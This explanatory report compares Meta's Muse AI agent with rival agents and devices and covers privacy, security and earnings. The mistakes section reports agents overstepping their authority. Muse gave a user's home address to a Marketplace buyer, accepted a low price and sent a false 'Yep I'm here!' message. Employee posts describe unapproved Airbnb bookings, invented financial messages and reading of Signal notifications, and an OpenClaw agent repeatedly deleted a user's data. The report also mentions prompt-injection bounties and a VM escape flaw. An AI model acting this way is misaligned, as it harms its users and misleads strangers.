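In other respects, Dots have caught up with Muse quickly. Since late October, users have been able to text them through iMessage and RCS, the successor to ordinary text messages (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI now lets you text your Dot agent*). American subscribers can let a Dot pay through ChatGPT Wallet, and they approve every purchase. With permission, a Dot can also use logins saved in 1Password. According to Keverenge (2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*), each Dot will soon have its own email address. Meta had promised the same feature for Muse in September.

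Dots are also available in more countries than Muse, which had reached four at last report. OpenAI offers Dots worldwide and extended them on December 2 to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, where regulatory approvals had delayed them.

It is unclear how many people use Dots. Ortiz, a reporter who had long been skeptical of agents, set one up on a whim and was amazed by what it pointed out without being asked. That is one person's experience, but it suggests that unprompted suggestions could win over people who don't know what to ask for.

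### OpenAI's hardware project with Jony Ive

In 2025, OpenAI announced that it was buying io, a hardware startup run by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, for $6.5 billion. Its first product is known only from press reports. MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) cited a report by The Information that OpenAI planned to release a speaker in early 2027. The speaker would learn about its users and their surroundings. OpenAI was also developing a lamp and considering glasses.

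Bloomberg later reported that the speaker has no screen, runs on a battery and has parts that move by themselves, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*. TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* gives its shape and approximate price.

If those reports are right, the speaker and the Muse Charm will cost about the same but have different uses. Several people might share a speaker in a kitchen, while the Charm goes on one person's keychain and has its own mobile connection. Meta has beaten OpenAI to selling a device made for an agent, though OpenAI may not have been trying to make one like the Charm.

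### Google's Gemini agents

Google's closest equivalent to Muse is a task mode in its Gemini app. The user switches from "Chat" to "Task" and gives Gemini an errand. Google introduced the mode for paying subscribers in October and made it free on November 17 in the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India. *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the Gemini app has more than a billion users a month.

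Gemini can sign in to websites with stored passwords. In the United States, it can also take instructions by text message and act on emails that users forward to it. It pays with tokenized cards, which replace the real card number with a substitute, much as Muse can through Link.

Gemini can also phone businesses, except in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska. This is useful because many garages and hairdressers take bookings only by phone. Google warns that Gemini still makes mistakes and sometimes leaves the final click to the user.

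Gemini can use other companies' apps directly on some phones. *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps* (Rijo, 2026) lists the Pixel 10, the Pixel 11 and Samsung's Galaxy S26. Gemini works inside a virtual phone, which is like Muse's virtual machine but runs phone apps, and the user confirms the order. In November, Google extended a test version to adults in the United Kingdom, India and Japan.

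Google has a separate agent for work. Hale (2026), in *Google reveals Gemini Agents*, described it in October as always on, with its own Gmail account. The agent competes less directly with Muse because employers have different needs from someone booking a haircut.

The number of people who use Gemini for tasks is also unknown. Its billion monthly users include people who only chat with it. But Google said the free version would reach "hundreds of millions of people." If that meant 300 million, only 1% of them would have to give Gemini a task each week to match the three million people who were prompting Muse weekly around October 1.

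### Android glasses from Samsung and Xreal

Samsung opened preorders on November 12 for its first smart glasses, which come in 30 styles, according to Shaik's *Samsung's Intelligent Eyewear glasses go on pre-order today in Korea and US* (2026). They run Gemini, start at $395, and ship on December 10 in South Korea and the United States. They also work with iPhones, according to Gizchina's *Samsung Gemini Glasses Ship Dec 10 From $395* (2026), so Samsung can sell them to the same people as Meta does.

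The headline *Google and Samsung's smart glasses are here, and they're cheaper than Meta's* (Bonggolto, 2026) is true of the new Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which start at $449, but not of Meta's own-brand glasses with cameras, which cost less than $349, according to Techsponential.

Samsung showed its glasses in July, two months before Connect, but Hall (2026), in *Samsung gave us more details on its smart glasses at Unpacked*, found that Samsung was still leaving out a few key details. It is also unclear whether wearers will be able to give Gemini whole tasks or only ask it questions, as wearers of Meta's glasses do with Meta AI.

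Google is also working on a wearable with Xreal, which makes glasses with built-in displays. Techsponential mentioned it in September among products "in various states of readiness."

### Apple, Amazon and smaller rivals

Apple had no real equivalent to Muse in the fall. In the article on Dots, Fried wrote that Apple's AI wasn't really at the agent stage, but that the newly revamped Siri would still matter because of its place on the iPhone. Apple is also developing wearables "behind closed doors," according to Techsponential, so they are the least certain products in this comparison.

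Amazon began earlier than Meta, announcing Alexa+ in February 2025. This version of its voice assistant, built on large language models, was priced at $19.99 a month or free with a Prime membership. Amazon said Alexa+ could book a table through OpenTable, order an Uber and navigate websites to arrange a repair. It designed Alexa+ mainly for its Echo home speakers and displays, whereas Muse started on the phone.

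The Information's *OpenAI Develops Features to Counter Grok Bot, Mulls Response to Meta’s Muse* grouped SpaceX's agent, Grok Bot, with Muse as personal agents for jobs that take several steps. Forlini also named Instinct, a startup with a similar agent, as a competitor to Muse and Dots.

### The products compared

The table covers the agents of the five largest companies. Amazon's terms date from the 2025 announcement, and the Siri entry is current as of late September 2026.

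| Agent | Acts in other companies' services? | Where it runs | Price | Known use | Devices on sale | Devices still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | Yes, through connectors and a browser | Meta's cloud | Free; paid plans at $20 and $100 a month | More than 3 million people prompting it weekly, around October 1 | Phones, computers, Muse Charm | Announced: AI glasses, Meta VR Glasses |
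| Dots (OpenAI) | Yes, through connected apps and a browser | OpenAI's cloud | From $20 a month, with ChatGPT Plus | Unknown | Phones, computers | Reported: speaker, lamp |
| Gemini tasks (Google) | Yes, through websites, phone calls and some phone apps | Virtual phone for apps; unconfirmed for other tasks | Free in six countries | Unknown; the whole app has more than 1 billion monthly users | Phones | On preorder: Samsung glasses with Gemini (tasks unconfirmed). In development: Xreal wearable |
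| Siri (Apple) | Not yet as an agent | Not applicable | Comes with the device | No agent to count | iPhones and other Apple devices | Reported: wearables |
| Alexa+ (Amazon) | Yes, through partners and some websites | Amazon's cloud | Free with Prime; otherwise $19.99 a month | Unknown | Echo speakers and displays, phones | None confirmed |

### Each company's advantages

#### Meta

Meta can offer Muse in apps people already open every day, such as WhatsApp. But users have been able to text Dots and Gemini since the fall, so having Muse in those apps now saves them little effort. Meta's larger advantage may be that it can promote Muse to the billions of people who use its apps.

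Muse's free version is still an advantage over OpenAI. Keverenge pointed out that Muse can watch eBay listings or flag missed emails for free, but thought ChatGPT Plus made more sense for people who already do much of their work in ChatGPT. Muse no longer has this advantage over Google in the United States and five other countries, some of which Muse may not have reached.

Rivals will find Meta's position in glasses harder to copy. Techsponential called it the leading smart-glasses company "by nearly any measure" and noted that sales of Ray-Ban Meta glasses had increased despite the backlash against wearable cameras. If Meta brings Muse to glasses people already own, it will have an audience before Samsung has shipped many pairs. Meta's technology offers less protection, because every device it announced at Connect uses chips from Qualcomm, which also sells them to other manufacturers.

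#### Apple and Google

Control of a phone's operating system may be an agent's most valuable advantage. A phone has its owner's location, messages and apps, and the operating system's maker decides how much of this other companies can use. *Sam Altman needs Jony Ive to create a physical AI device* (Edwards, 2026) reports former Apple executive Tony Fadell's view that privacy rules stop OpenAI from reading this kind of data on the iPhone. OpenAI could collect the data directly with its own device.

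Meta is in much the same position as OpenAI. If a user is stuck in traffic on the way to dinner, an agent built into the phone could combine the location, the calendar and the traffic, then offer to move the reservation. Muse would need permission to use each of them, and the phone's rules might still stop it from checking the location all evening. The Charm and the glasses give Meta a microphone, a camera and a connection that it controls, but only for people who buy another device.

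Google is already using this advantage. Gemini can operate a ride app that has no useful website. Many Gemini users keep their mail and calendars with Google, so they can let the agent read their email without sharing it with another company, which should appeal to people who distrust Meta. But Google, like Meta, earns most of its money from advertising, so its agent raises the same doubts about whose interests it serves.

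Google's control has limits, however. Gemini can use apps only on certain phones, and on iPhones Google must also follow Apple's rules. When Thirumalai (2026) wrote *Gemini Intelligence*, Google was still extending its newer AI features to more phones, such as the Motorola Signature 27.

Apple has a similar advantage but no agent that uses it. A software update could quickly change that by putting one on phones people already carry. Apple also has a better reputation for privacy than Meta, which would help when it asked for access to people's messages.

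#### OpenAI

Techsponential says OpenAI has hundreds of millions of subscribers. Many have used ChatGPT for years, and Keverenge noted that a Dot can draw on ChatGPT's memory of their work. A new Muse user has to explain more, or connect more accounts, before the agent has as much context. OpenAI's weakness is that people who use a chatbot won't necessarily pay $20 a month for an agent.

OpenAI may also find it easier to win users' trust, because it does not have Meta's history with social networks. But letting an agent read email requires more trust than using a chatbot, whichever company runs it.

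#### Amazon

Amazon runs its own store and can keep other agents out, as it has done with Muse. It also knows what its customers have bought. If someone asks for "the same coffee filters," Amazon's assistant can look up the order, while Muse might have to search the user's email for a receipt. These advantages help much less with a dentist's appointment or a phone contract. If Amazon lets Muse in for a fee, it will earn money from a rival's agent but give customers less reason to use its own.

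### What Meta did first

OpenAI sold the public an agent before Meta did. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Can Complete Tasks For You* (2025) described ChatGPT agent almost 14 months before Muse. The agent could connect to outside services, and OpenAI suggested asking it to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients. The Information credits OpenAI with pioneering AI that can take over web browsers. Google had shown its own agent, Gemini Spark, by May 2026, judging by the picture in *Google just made its best Gemini agent free* (Bonggolto, 2026).

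Meta has a better claim to being the first to offer a free agent that works around the clock and is simple enough for most people. Techsponential wrote that Muse surprised the industry by making it easy and free to run AI jobs in the background. OpenClaw came earlier but was too technical for most people. Muse came out three weeks before Dots and ten weeks before Google made Gemini's task mode free.

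Muse's ten-week lead is short, but it could matter because regular users who moved to Gemini would have to repeat some of their setup. By then, they might have connected a mailbox, stored several logins and told Muse about a child's allergies. People who tried Muse once and forgot about it have no such reason to stay, so the value of the lead depends more on how many people use Muse regularly than on its millions of downloads.

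Meta was the first company of its size to try a device like the Charm, ahead of Apple, Google and OpenAI, and it started selling the Charm on December 1. In the report from Connect, Fried called Meta the first tech giant to unveil plans for "an entirely new category of device," but the category was not entirely new, because Humane had already sold its Ai Pin.

Meta has given no date for bringing Muse to its glasses, while Samsung's glasses arrive on December 10. If the version of Gemini on Samsung's glasses can carry out tasks, Google could have an agent on glasses before Meta does, even though Meta has worked on glasses for years.

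## Mistakes, security reports and privacy

In September 2026, a YouTuber named Matt Robb let Muse manage his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day while he was trying to sell a keyboard. He later wrote on Threads that Muse had told people his address and agreed to a lowball price, and that he didn't find out until late that night.

By then a buyer had already visited and left. *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) reconstructs the evening from Muse's summary, which Robb posted as a screenshot. The buyer reached his building at about 9:15 p.m. and sent several messages. At 9:27 Muse replied "Yep I'm here!" although Robb wasn't available. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then sent an apology from Robb's account and offered to try again another day.

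David Singleton, the Meta vice president who had explained Muse's security design at the launch, said he had contacted Robb to investigate. He said that when Meta looked into similar reports, it consistently found that Muse had followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Robb disputed this, saying Muse asked about the sale only after the buyer had arrived.

Singleton was describing earlier complaints, so his statement does not settle this one. Muse's audit trail should show whether it asked and when.

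When Robb handed over his listings, he let Muse answer buyers in his name, and he probably expected some haggling. But accepting a price, giving out a home address and arranging a pickup are separate decisions, and Muse could have asked him before each one. Meta's launch announcement gives emails and purchases as examples of sensitive actions that need approval. Muse's message to the buyer was neither, but it was riskier than most emails because it sent a stranger to Robb's building.

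Robb has since told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him. That rule would have prevented the visit, but it would not stop Muse from telling a buyer something false when it answers messages.

An OpenClaw agent did more damage in February, when it kept deleting the data of Meta's Summer Yue. According to Axios, she had given it access to her email. Muse's Sentinel is meant to guard against this, but it can only help if it recognizes which actions the user would want to stop. If Robb's account is right, it failed to recognize one in his case.

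### Reports from Meta's employees

Some of the most detailed complaints came from inside Meta. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) described more than two dozen internal posts about things Muse had done without being asked. Employees received messages about childcare requests they had not made and products they had not ordered. One man had been using Muse to follow the weather and tides for fishing when it added the balances of a Capital One account and a Charles Schwab account. He had never discussed banking with it and feared that the balances belonged to someone else.

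*An extreme privacy violation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that another employee said Muse had booked a nonrefundable Airbnb stay without permission. A third employee said it had offered to message a seller about a coffee table, in a conversation that was not the employee's own.

Meta called these "isolated incidents." It said that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, or information the AI model had made up, and that the company had already dealt with them. A member of the superintelligence lab told colleagues that Muse has built-in prompts that push it to contact users between conversations, and that it seemed to invent messages in response. He said the invented messages tended to be about the most uncomfortable topics, such as money and security.

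*This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) described the stray messages as confirmed hallucinations. That confirmation seems to rest on Meta's own account, because Reuters could not establish whether the balances were real. An amount given to the cent is not evidence either way, since a language model can invent a precise number as easily as a round one.

If the balances were real, the separation between users' virtual machines, which is the basis of Meta's security design, had failed. If Muse made them up, no account data leaked, but people may still act on false information about their money. Hallucination does not explain the Airbnb booking, if Muse really made it.

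Meta's spokesperson told Ma that employees test versions of Muse that differ from the public ones and include some functions not available elsewhere. Testing is meant to find problems, so a long list of staff complaints does not show that customers have the same ones. The list also does not give a failure rate, because the posts do not show how many tasks succeeded.

#### Access to Signal messages

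One complaint extended beyond the test versions. An employee said Muse had reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although she had not given it access to other apps. A colleague then found that his Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Reuters checked the report with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society. Muse read Signal messages on an Android phone and a Mac but failed to do so on an iPhone.

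Meta answered that Muse can open other apps only with permissions that people explicitly grant. It said Android users have to opt in to notification access, and Mac users have to confirm their choice a second time in the settings.

The employee and the company disagree about whether there was consent. Someone may well have tapped "allow" during setup without understanding that this included private messages from a service they never connected. The friend or sister who wrote the message did not agree to anything.

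Apple changed its operating system that week to give people more control over how agents use their data. An Inc. Magazine columnist had accused Muse of reading private chats in the Messages app on his Mac.

#### Who is responsible

Meta warns new users that Muse may make mistakes, and its terms of service make them responsible for what the agent does. Under those terms, Robb would be responsible for the sale and the false reply, though a court might disagree.

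The terms also weaken an argument that Zuckerberg has made against industry-wide safety standards. Paul reported that Zuckerberg cited Muse's protections and argued that companies already have reasons to build safe products, because they want people's trust and want to avoid legal risks. The legal risk is smaller for a company whose customers have accepted responsibility for its agent's mistakes.

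According to Ma, JPMorgan Chase chief executive Jamie Dimon said the bank would not let agents access customers' accounts and act on their behalf.

### Security reports and the bug bounty

Koebler (2026) reported in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that Meta employees found security flaws in Muse before the launch and that outside researchers found others afterward. Meta replied that it was proud of its work to make Muse safe, secure and private.

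Meta also strengthened its safety warning to users in September after an outside researcher reported a security vulnerability, according to Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026). The report came through Meta's bug bounty program, which pays people who find and report security problems.

Meta ran the program privately while developing Muse and opened it to everyone on launch day. It pays up to $300,000 for a valid report. A successful prompt injection can earn up to $130,000 even if it affects only one user. Sheasha presented the bounty as one of several checks, along with testing by employees and simulated attacks.

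Large rewards give skilled people a reason to report a flaw instead of selling it to criminals. Users still cannot infer from the rewards how many flaws remain, and a program for security researchers might not have detected the problem Robb had, since the buyer was an ordinary customer.

Muse's chat-sharing feature also exposed private information. Meta suspended it in October after researchers got access to 6,800 shared conversations, some of which contained internal company documents (Washenko, 2026, *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*).

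### Meta's privacy promises

Meta made three privacy promises about Muse in its launch announcement and added one about its glasses at Connect. Two are rules Meta has set for itself. The other two would use encryption and special hardware to keep Meta from reading people's data, but neither was clearly in place by early December.

| Promise | What it protects | From whom | On by default? | Technical or policy? | Position in early December |
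|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing with ad systems | Conversations and data in the virtual machine | Meta's advertising systems | Yes | Policy | In force since launch |
| Opt-out from model training | Interactions with Muse | Meta's AI developers | No; users have to opt out | Policy, with a setting | Available since launch |
| Muse Confidential VM | Everything in the virtual machine, including conversations | Meta as a whole | Probably not; planned as an option | Technical | Promised for 2026; release unconfirmed |
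| Private Processing for AI glasses | Data the glasses send to the cloud | Meta and anyone between the glasses and the cloud | Unclear | Technical | In preparation in September; release unconfirmed |

#### Advertising

Meta promised to keep users' conversations with Muse and the other data in the virtual machine away from its ad systems. This would include a question about a rash, for example, or any medical emails stored in the virtual machine.

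Users have to trust Meta to follow this rule, and Meta could change it. The rule also leaves a gap when Muse acts outside the virtual machine. Many online shops report their sales to Meta to measure how well their ads work. If Muse buys a skin cream from one of them, the shop might report the purchase to Meta even though Muse did not. Meta's announcement does not address this.

#### Model training

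Axios reported that Meta can by default use what people ask its models, but that users can turn this off. Many people never change default settings, particularly in an app that Meta advertises as needing no technical experience.

Opting out stops training on a user's data, but some of that data still has to leave the virtual machine for processing. Sheasha wrote that separate models also check the main model's inputs and outputs for prompt injection and other dangers. These checks make Muse safer, but they mean that more of Meta's software handles the conversation.

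The setting can also be changed only by the user. If the "interactions" Meta trains on include emails that Muse has read, the people who wrote those emails cannot opt out, and most will not know that an agent has read them.

#### The Confidential VM

Only company policy now keeps Meta's staff from looking inside a user's virtual machine. The Muse Confidential VM would make that impossible, if it works as Meta has described. Meta would encrypt the whole machine with a key that only the user holds. According to SiliconANGLE, the machine would run in a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer's hardware that hides its contents even from the company operating the computer.

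That would protect people from a curious employee or a later policy change. It would also prevent Meta from handing readable data to the police or a court.

A Confidential VM would not make Muse any more reliable. The agent could still give a buyer its owner's address, because it would have the same access to the owner's accounts. Complaints like Robb's might become harder to investigate, since Meta could see only what the user chose to show.

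Meta's announcement also does not explain what happens to the AI model, which runs outside the virtual machine today. Meta will be able to read what Muse sends to the model unless the computers that run the model have similar protection.

Meta promised the Confidential VM for "later this year," and Axios reported that the company was aiming for the end of 2026, so it was not yet overdue in early December. Fried described it as an option, so people who do not choose it will presumably continue to rely on Meta's policy.

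#### Private Processing for glasses

Private Processing is a system for protecting the data that glasses send to Meta's servers while the servers process it. Fried compared it with Apple's Private Cloud Compute. According to *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* (Pogorelec, 2026), the protection also covers storage.

Meta had already built a version for WhatsApp, where it lets AI summarize messages without exposing them to the company. Meta's *private processing technical whitepaper* sets out the requirements for that version:

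- Only the program that handles a request can decrypt it. Meta, WhatsApp and any company that relays the data cannot.
- No other system can get at the data during processing.
- Meta cannot start sending someone's data to the system unless that person does something first.
- The app clearly shows when a request uses Private Processing.

The security firm Trail of Bits audited the WhatsApp version before its release. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the audit found several vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model and that Meta patched all of them. The firm concluded that trusted execution environments "aren't a silver bullet."

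It is encouraging that Meta let outsiders look for problems before the public used the system and then publish what they found. But the result also shows that a design meant to lock Meta out can fail. The Confidential VM will depend on the same kind of hardware, which users cannot inspect themselves, so an independent audit would be much better evidence than Meta's description.

It is also unclear whether the glasses version will cover requests to Muse, which has its own virtual machine, or only questions to the Meta AI assistant.

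### Objections from privacy groups and states

In *Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, objects to how much information Meta gathers. Some experts also had privacy concerns about the app's advertised features, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026).

Meta generally responds to such worries by saying that users control what Muse can access. This does distinguish Muse from software that collects data without asking. But an agent becomes more useful with every account it can access. Someone who connects only a calendar will be well protected but get little help, so the product encourages people to share more.

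In November, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, began leading a multi-state investigation of Muse. MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) attributes the investigation to reports that Muse profiled users and exposed data such as bank balances.

Meta had already said that many of the suspected mix-ups involving balances were hallucinations. The states may be able to check that claim, because attorneys general, unlike reporters, can generally demand a company's records. Those records could show whether the balances matched real accounts.

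Profiling is harder to judge because Meta advertises Muse's memory, which is a form of it. Meta says users who dislike this can tell Muse to forget specific things. A helpful agent needs a lot of information about its owner, so privacy depends more on who else can use that information. Until the Confidential VM arrives, the limits on Meta's own use are mostly policies.

### Cameras and bystanders

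All of these protections are for Meta's customers. Someone recorded by another person's glasses has no account or settings, and often doesn't know it is happening.

On October 29, two Democratic senators opened an inquiry into allegations that Meta's glasses capture sensitive images of users and bystanders without consent and that Meta trains AI models on the data, according to Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks*. Slashdot's *Two US Senators Raise Privacy Concerns About Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'* (2026) identifies them as Ron Wyden of Oregon and Edward Markey of Massachusetts. They asked Meta to say before Thanksgiving whether it had examined the product's effects on human rights and tested its safety. *Senators are looking into 'serious privacy risks' with Meta's AI glasses* (Dent, 2026) reports that they also asked how Meta was reducing the privacy risks.

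Meta had offered two partial answers to privacy concerns at Connect a month earlier. The first was new glasses without cameras, which Techsponential described as a response to those concerns. They help bystanders only when the wearer buys them instead of a pair with a camera. The second was Private Processing, which would keep Meta from seeing some of what the other glasses capture. That would address the worry about Meta and AI training, but a wearer could still film a stranger and post the video.

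It is harder to tell when someone is filming you with camera glasses than with a phone, because the wearer may just be looking in your direction. People have largely accepted that phones can film strangers, but holding up a phone is easy to notice.

Techsponential's analyst thought Meta needed to explain its system fully and ensure that the glasses cannot record when nobody is wearing them or without a signal to others, and that neither Meta nor its contractors can view the footage. He also suggested treating pictures taken for the AI differently from pictures taken for the wearer. When someone asks the assistant about what they are looking at, Meta could use the image to answer the question without letting a person see it or training on it. Apple does something similar with new summary tools on its watch.

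That approach would suit an agent well. To buy tickets from a concert poster, Muse needs the band's name and the date, but it doesn't need to keep a picture of the people standing next to the poster. Meta could not apply the same rule to every image, because hands-free photos and videos are a large part of why people buy the glasses.

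## Muse after Connect: small businesses, newer models and results

On September 28, in the week after Connect, Meta started Meta Enterprise Platform, which sells AI to other companies. A day later it launched Muse for Small Business, which adds business tools to the personal agent.

### Meta's products for businesses

Meta hired Chirantan "CJ" Desai to lead the new platform (Meta, 2026). Zuckerberg explained the reasoning on Meta's third-quarter earnings call on October 21. Training a model is a large fixed cost, so once Meta has a strong one, it wants to sell as much use of it as possible at a high margin. According to the Chinese translation of the call in 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026), the products include the Muse Code agent for programmers and an API that lets other companies build Meta's models into their own software.

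Muse for Small Business is the same agent as the personal version, with more connectors and skills. *Meta gives small businesses an AI agent that knows their work* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that owners can connect their Instagram statistics, Facebook Pages and Meta ad accounts, along with outside services such as Shopify, Stripe and the bookkeeping program QuickBooks. The agent is free for most uses, and owners who want more can subscribe.

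Owners can also set broad goals, such as "run my business" or "find new customers" (Foroudian, 2026, *Meta Muse for Small Business Automates Operations*). Wang said that plumbers, grocery store owners and farmers were already using Muse for their work (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches Muse AI for SMBs*).

Meta also has an older product with a similar name, Meta Business Agent, which answers a business's customers, while Muse works for the owner. More than one million businesses use Meta Business Agent on WhatsApp and Messenger, according to WhatsApp Business.

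| Product | Who uses it | What it does | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Enterprise Platform | Companies and software developers | Provides Meta's models, Muse Code and other services | Unclear for the platform as a whole |
| Muse for Small Business | Owners of small businesses | Analyzes the business, drafts work and carries out approved tasks | Free for most uses; paid plans for more |
| Meta Business Agent | A business's customers | Answers questions in chat | Free in June, when Quartz (2026) reported that Meta planned paid tiers |

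An agent for a business can harm more people than a personal one. If Muse puts the wrong date in someone's calendar, the mistake mostly affects that person. If it emails the wrong price to a shop's mailing list, hundreds of customers may expect the shop to honor it. The shop's connected accounts also hold customers' names and orders, though those customers never chose to use Muse.

Meta says Muse will not publish, send or spend anything without the owner's approval. That protects an owner who reads the requests, but a goal as broad as "run my business" could produce a lot of them, and many owners use an agent because they have little time.

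### Planning an advertising campaign

In one of Meta's examples, an owner asks Muse to find out what is working in their ads and posts, then draft a new campaign. Suppose the owner runs a bakery and spent $200 on each of two ads. The first brought in 40 orders for a $12 box of cookies, and the second brought in 10 orders for a $90 birthday cake.

Muse can read the spending in the bakery's Meta ad account and the orders in Shopify. The cookie ad produced $480 in sales and the cake ad $900. But if QuickBooks shows that a box of cookies costs $4 to make and a cake costs $65, the cookie ad was more profitable despite its lower sales. After production and ad costs, the bakery made $120 from the cookies and $50 from the cakes.

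Muse would then draft a new cookie campaign, perhaps using the bakery's own templates in the design program Canva. The owner would check the text, picture and budget before Muse published anything.

The sums are easy, but the owner would have had to collect the numbers from three programs. The sums also don't show how many of the 40 cookie buyers would have come without the ad. If most would have, the best advice is to stop advertising.

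That advice would cost Meta money, since advertising brought in $63.1 billion of its $64.6 billion in third-quarter revenue. Nothing suggests that Muse pushes owners to buy ads they do not need, but an owner who relies on it for the analysis would have trouble noticing if it did.

### Muse Wonder and Muse Ember

On October 12, Meta released two AI models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) describes them as the company's most capable models so far, with state-of-the-art performance on personal and professional agent tasks.

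The Muse agent now uses a new model, Muse Wonder. Zuckerberg told investors that it had improved Muse's answers and that people were using the agent more and staying with it longer. But he spoke only nine days after the model's release, which is too soon to learn much about retention unless Meta had tested the model in Muse beforehand.

According to *Meta's Muse AI* (Sunny K S, 2026), the paid plans seemed to offer only more capacity at launch, but Zuckerberg said on the call that people could also subscribe for more advanced models. A free user's Muse may therefore run on a weaker model for at least some jobs.

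Zuckerberg also promised smaller models that would match Muse Wonder at a lower cost. By November 9, Meta had released a low-cost model, Muse Ember, but it is unclear whether the agent uses it.

#### What general test scores mean for Muse

General ability matters in an agent because small mistakes add up over a long job. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 20-step job without a mistake about 82% of the time. At 97% per step, that falls to 54%. A better model is also more likely to handle a changed website or a hotel's confusing terms.

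However, an agent whose model scores 50% higher on a general test will not necessarily complete 50% more errands. Many errands are easy for both models. Booking a haircut takes little reasoning, and success may depend more on the salon's website or on Muse having the right connector than on the model.

A general score also does not show whether Muse asks its owner before giving the owner's address to a stranger. A better model might avoid this mistake, but Meta could also prevent it by making Sentinel require approval. A test of everyday tasks, such as OpenAI's LifeVal, would be more informative about Muse, especially if it also counted actions the user did not want.

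For a free product, a model's running cost may matter as much as its score. If an average job cost Meta 50 cents with Muse Wonder, 2.5 million jobs a day would cost $1.25 million. A model that cost a fiftieth as much to run would reduce that to $25,000. Meta's real costs will differ, but it has a strong reason to use a cheap model for simple jobs and the expensive one for harder work, as OpenAI does with Dots.

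Zuckerberg's list of Meta's recent releases also included Muse Spark Open, a second model that people can download and run themselves. The model comes without Muse's connectors, stored logins or Sentinel.

### More than 10 million users

Zuckerberg told investors that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse by October 21 (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). About a quarter of them, or roughly 2.5 million people, used it on any given day.

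An outside estimate supports this. Sensor Tower put the app's daily users at 2.5 million on October 16, according to Ammon News' *Meta’s Muse hits 10M US downloads in 40 days* (2026). The two figures may not cover the same people, since Sensor Tower's covers only the app.

Sensor Tower also estimated that 23% of new American users were still using the app after 14 days, compared with an average of 16% for rivals such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Those rivals had been available for much longer, so their most enthusiastic users had probably joined earlier, while Muse's new users in October still included many of the people most eager to try an agent.

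Zuckerberg said Muse had started at more than twice the level of Threads. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) places this remark beside the 10 million figure, but Threads reached 100 million users within days of launching. In the Chinese translation, he compares how many users kept coming back, which makes more sense.

Meta was also promoting Muse even more heavily than in September. Sensor Tower estimated that Muse's share of the company's advertising spending rose from 23% to 39% in October, though EconoTimes pointed out that these percentages do not show how much Meta spent. Muse's popularity will be easier to judge once Meta advertises it less.

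#### What people buy

According to the translation, shopping was the most common use of Muse, with more than a quarter of users doing something related to it, and the average order, including travel, was above $200. Travel can raise the average considerably. For example, nine orders of $50 and one trip for $1,600 average $205.

Zuckerberg said Meta had to ask Stripe to raise credit limits in Muse's first week because purchases exceeded everyone's expectations. Stripe declined to comment to Osmonbekov. Plaid, which connects payment apps to bank accounts, told Meta it had never seen so much activity through its connector on another service, according to Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*.

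### What Muse costs and what it could earn

Meta's revenue grew 26% in the third quarter, but its free cash flow fell to negative $2.1 billion from $10.6 billion a year earlier, according to Gerut (2026) in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. Free cash flow is the money left after a company pays for its operations and investments. Meta spent $34.9 billion on capital investments that quarter and expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion over the full year.

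Muse contributed little to the quarter's revenue. It was available for only the last 23 days, and Meta earned about $1.5 billion outside advertising, much of it from WhatsApp messaging, other subscriptions and devices.

Zuckerberg acknowledged Muse needs a lot of computing power. He expected Meta to make it more than ten times as efficient within a year, and said the company was building enough capacity to serve over a billion people in the next few years. If efficiency kept improving quickly, Muse could become highly profitable within several years.

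A tenfold improvement might cut Meta's bill by less than 90%. If Muse becomes cheaper to run, Meta may let it do more in the background, such as checking prices every hour instead of every morning. More users would also raise the bill.

Computing costs are also one reason Meta has not released Muse worldwide. Muse was already available in the United States when it launched in Canada in September, and at last report it was available in four countries.

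#### Fees and subscriptions

Meta usually builds a large audience before it tries to make money from a product. Zuckerberg said it would do so "somewhat sooner" with Muse because of the computing costs and the amount of shopping people already do through it. Businesses will pay the fee on sales, and heavy users and companies will pay for subscriptions.

Meta earns several hundred dollars a year from each American who uses its apps, and Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more than that per user. If Meta charged shops 3% of each sale, a person would have to buy $10,000 worth of goods and travel a year through Muse to bring in $300, or about one $200 order a week.

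A few people may shop that much, but most users were not using Muse for shopping in October. A $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year, which is much closer to the target, but Meta expects most people to use Muse for free. To reach the target, Meta would need a higher fee, far more shopping or another source of income.

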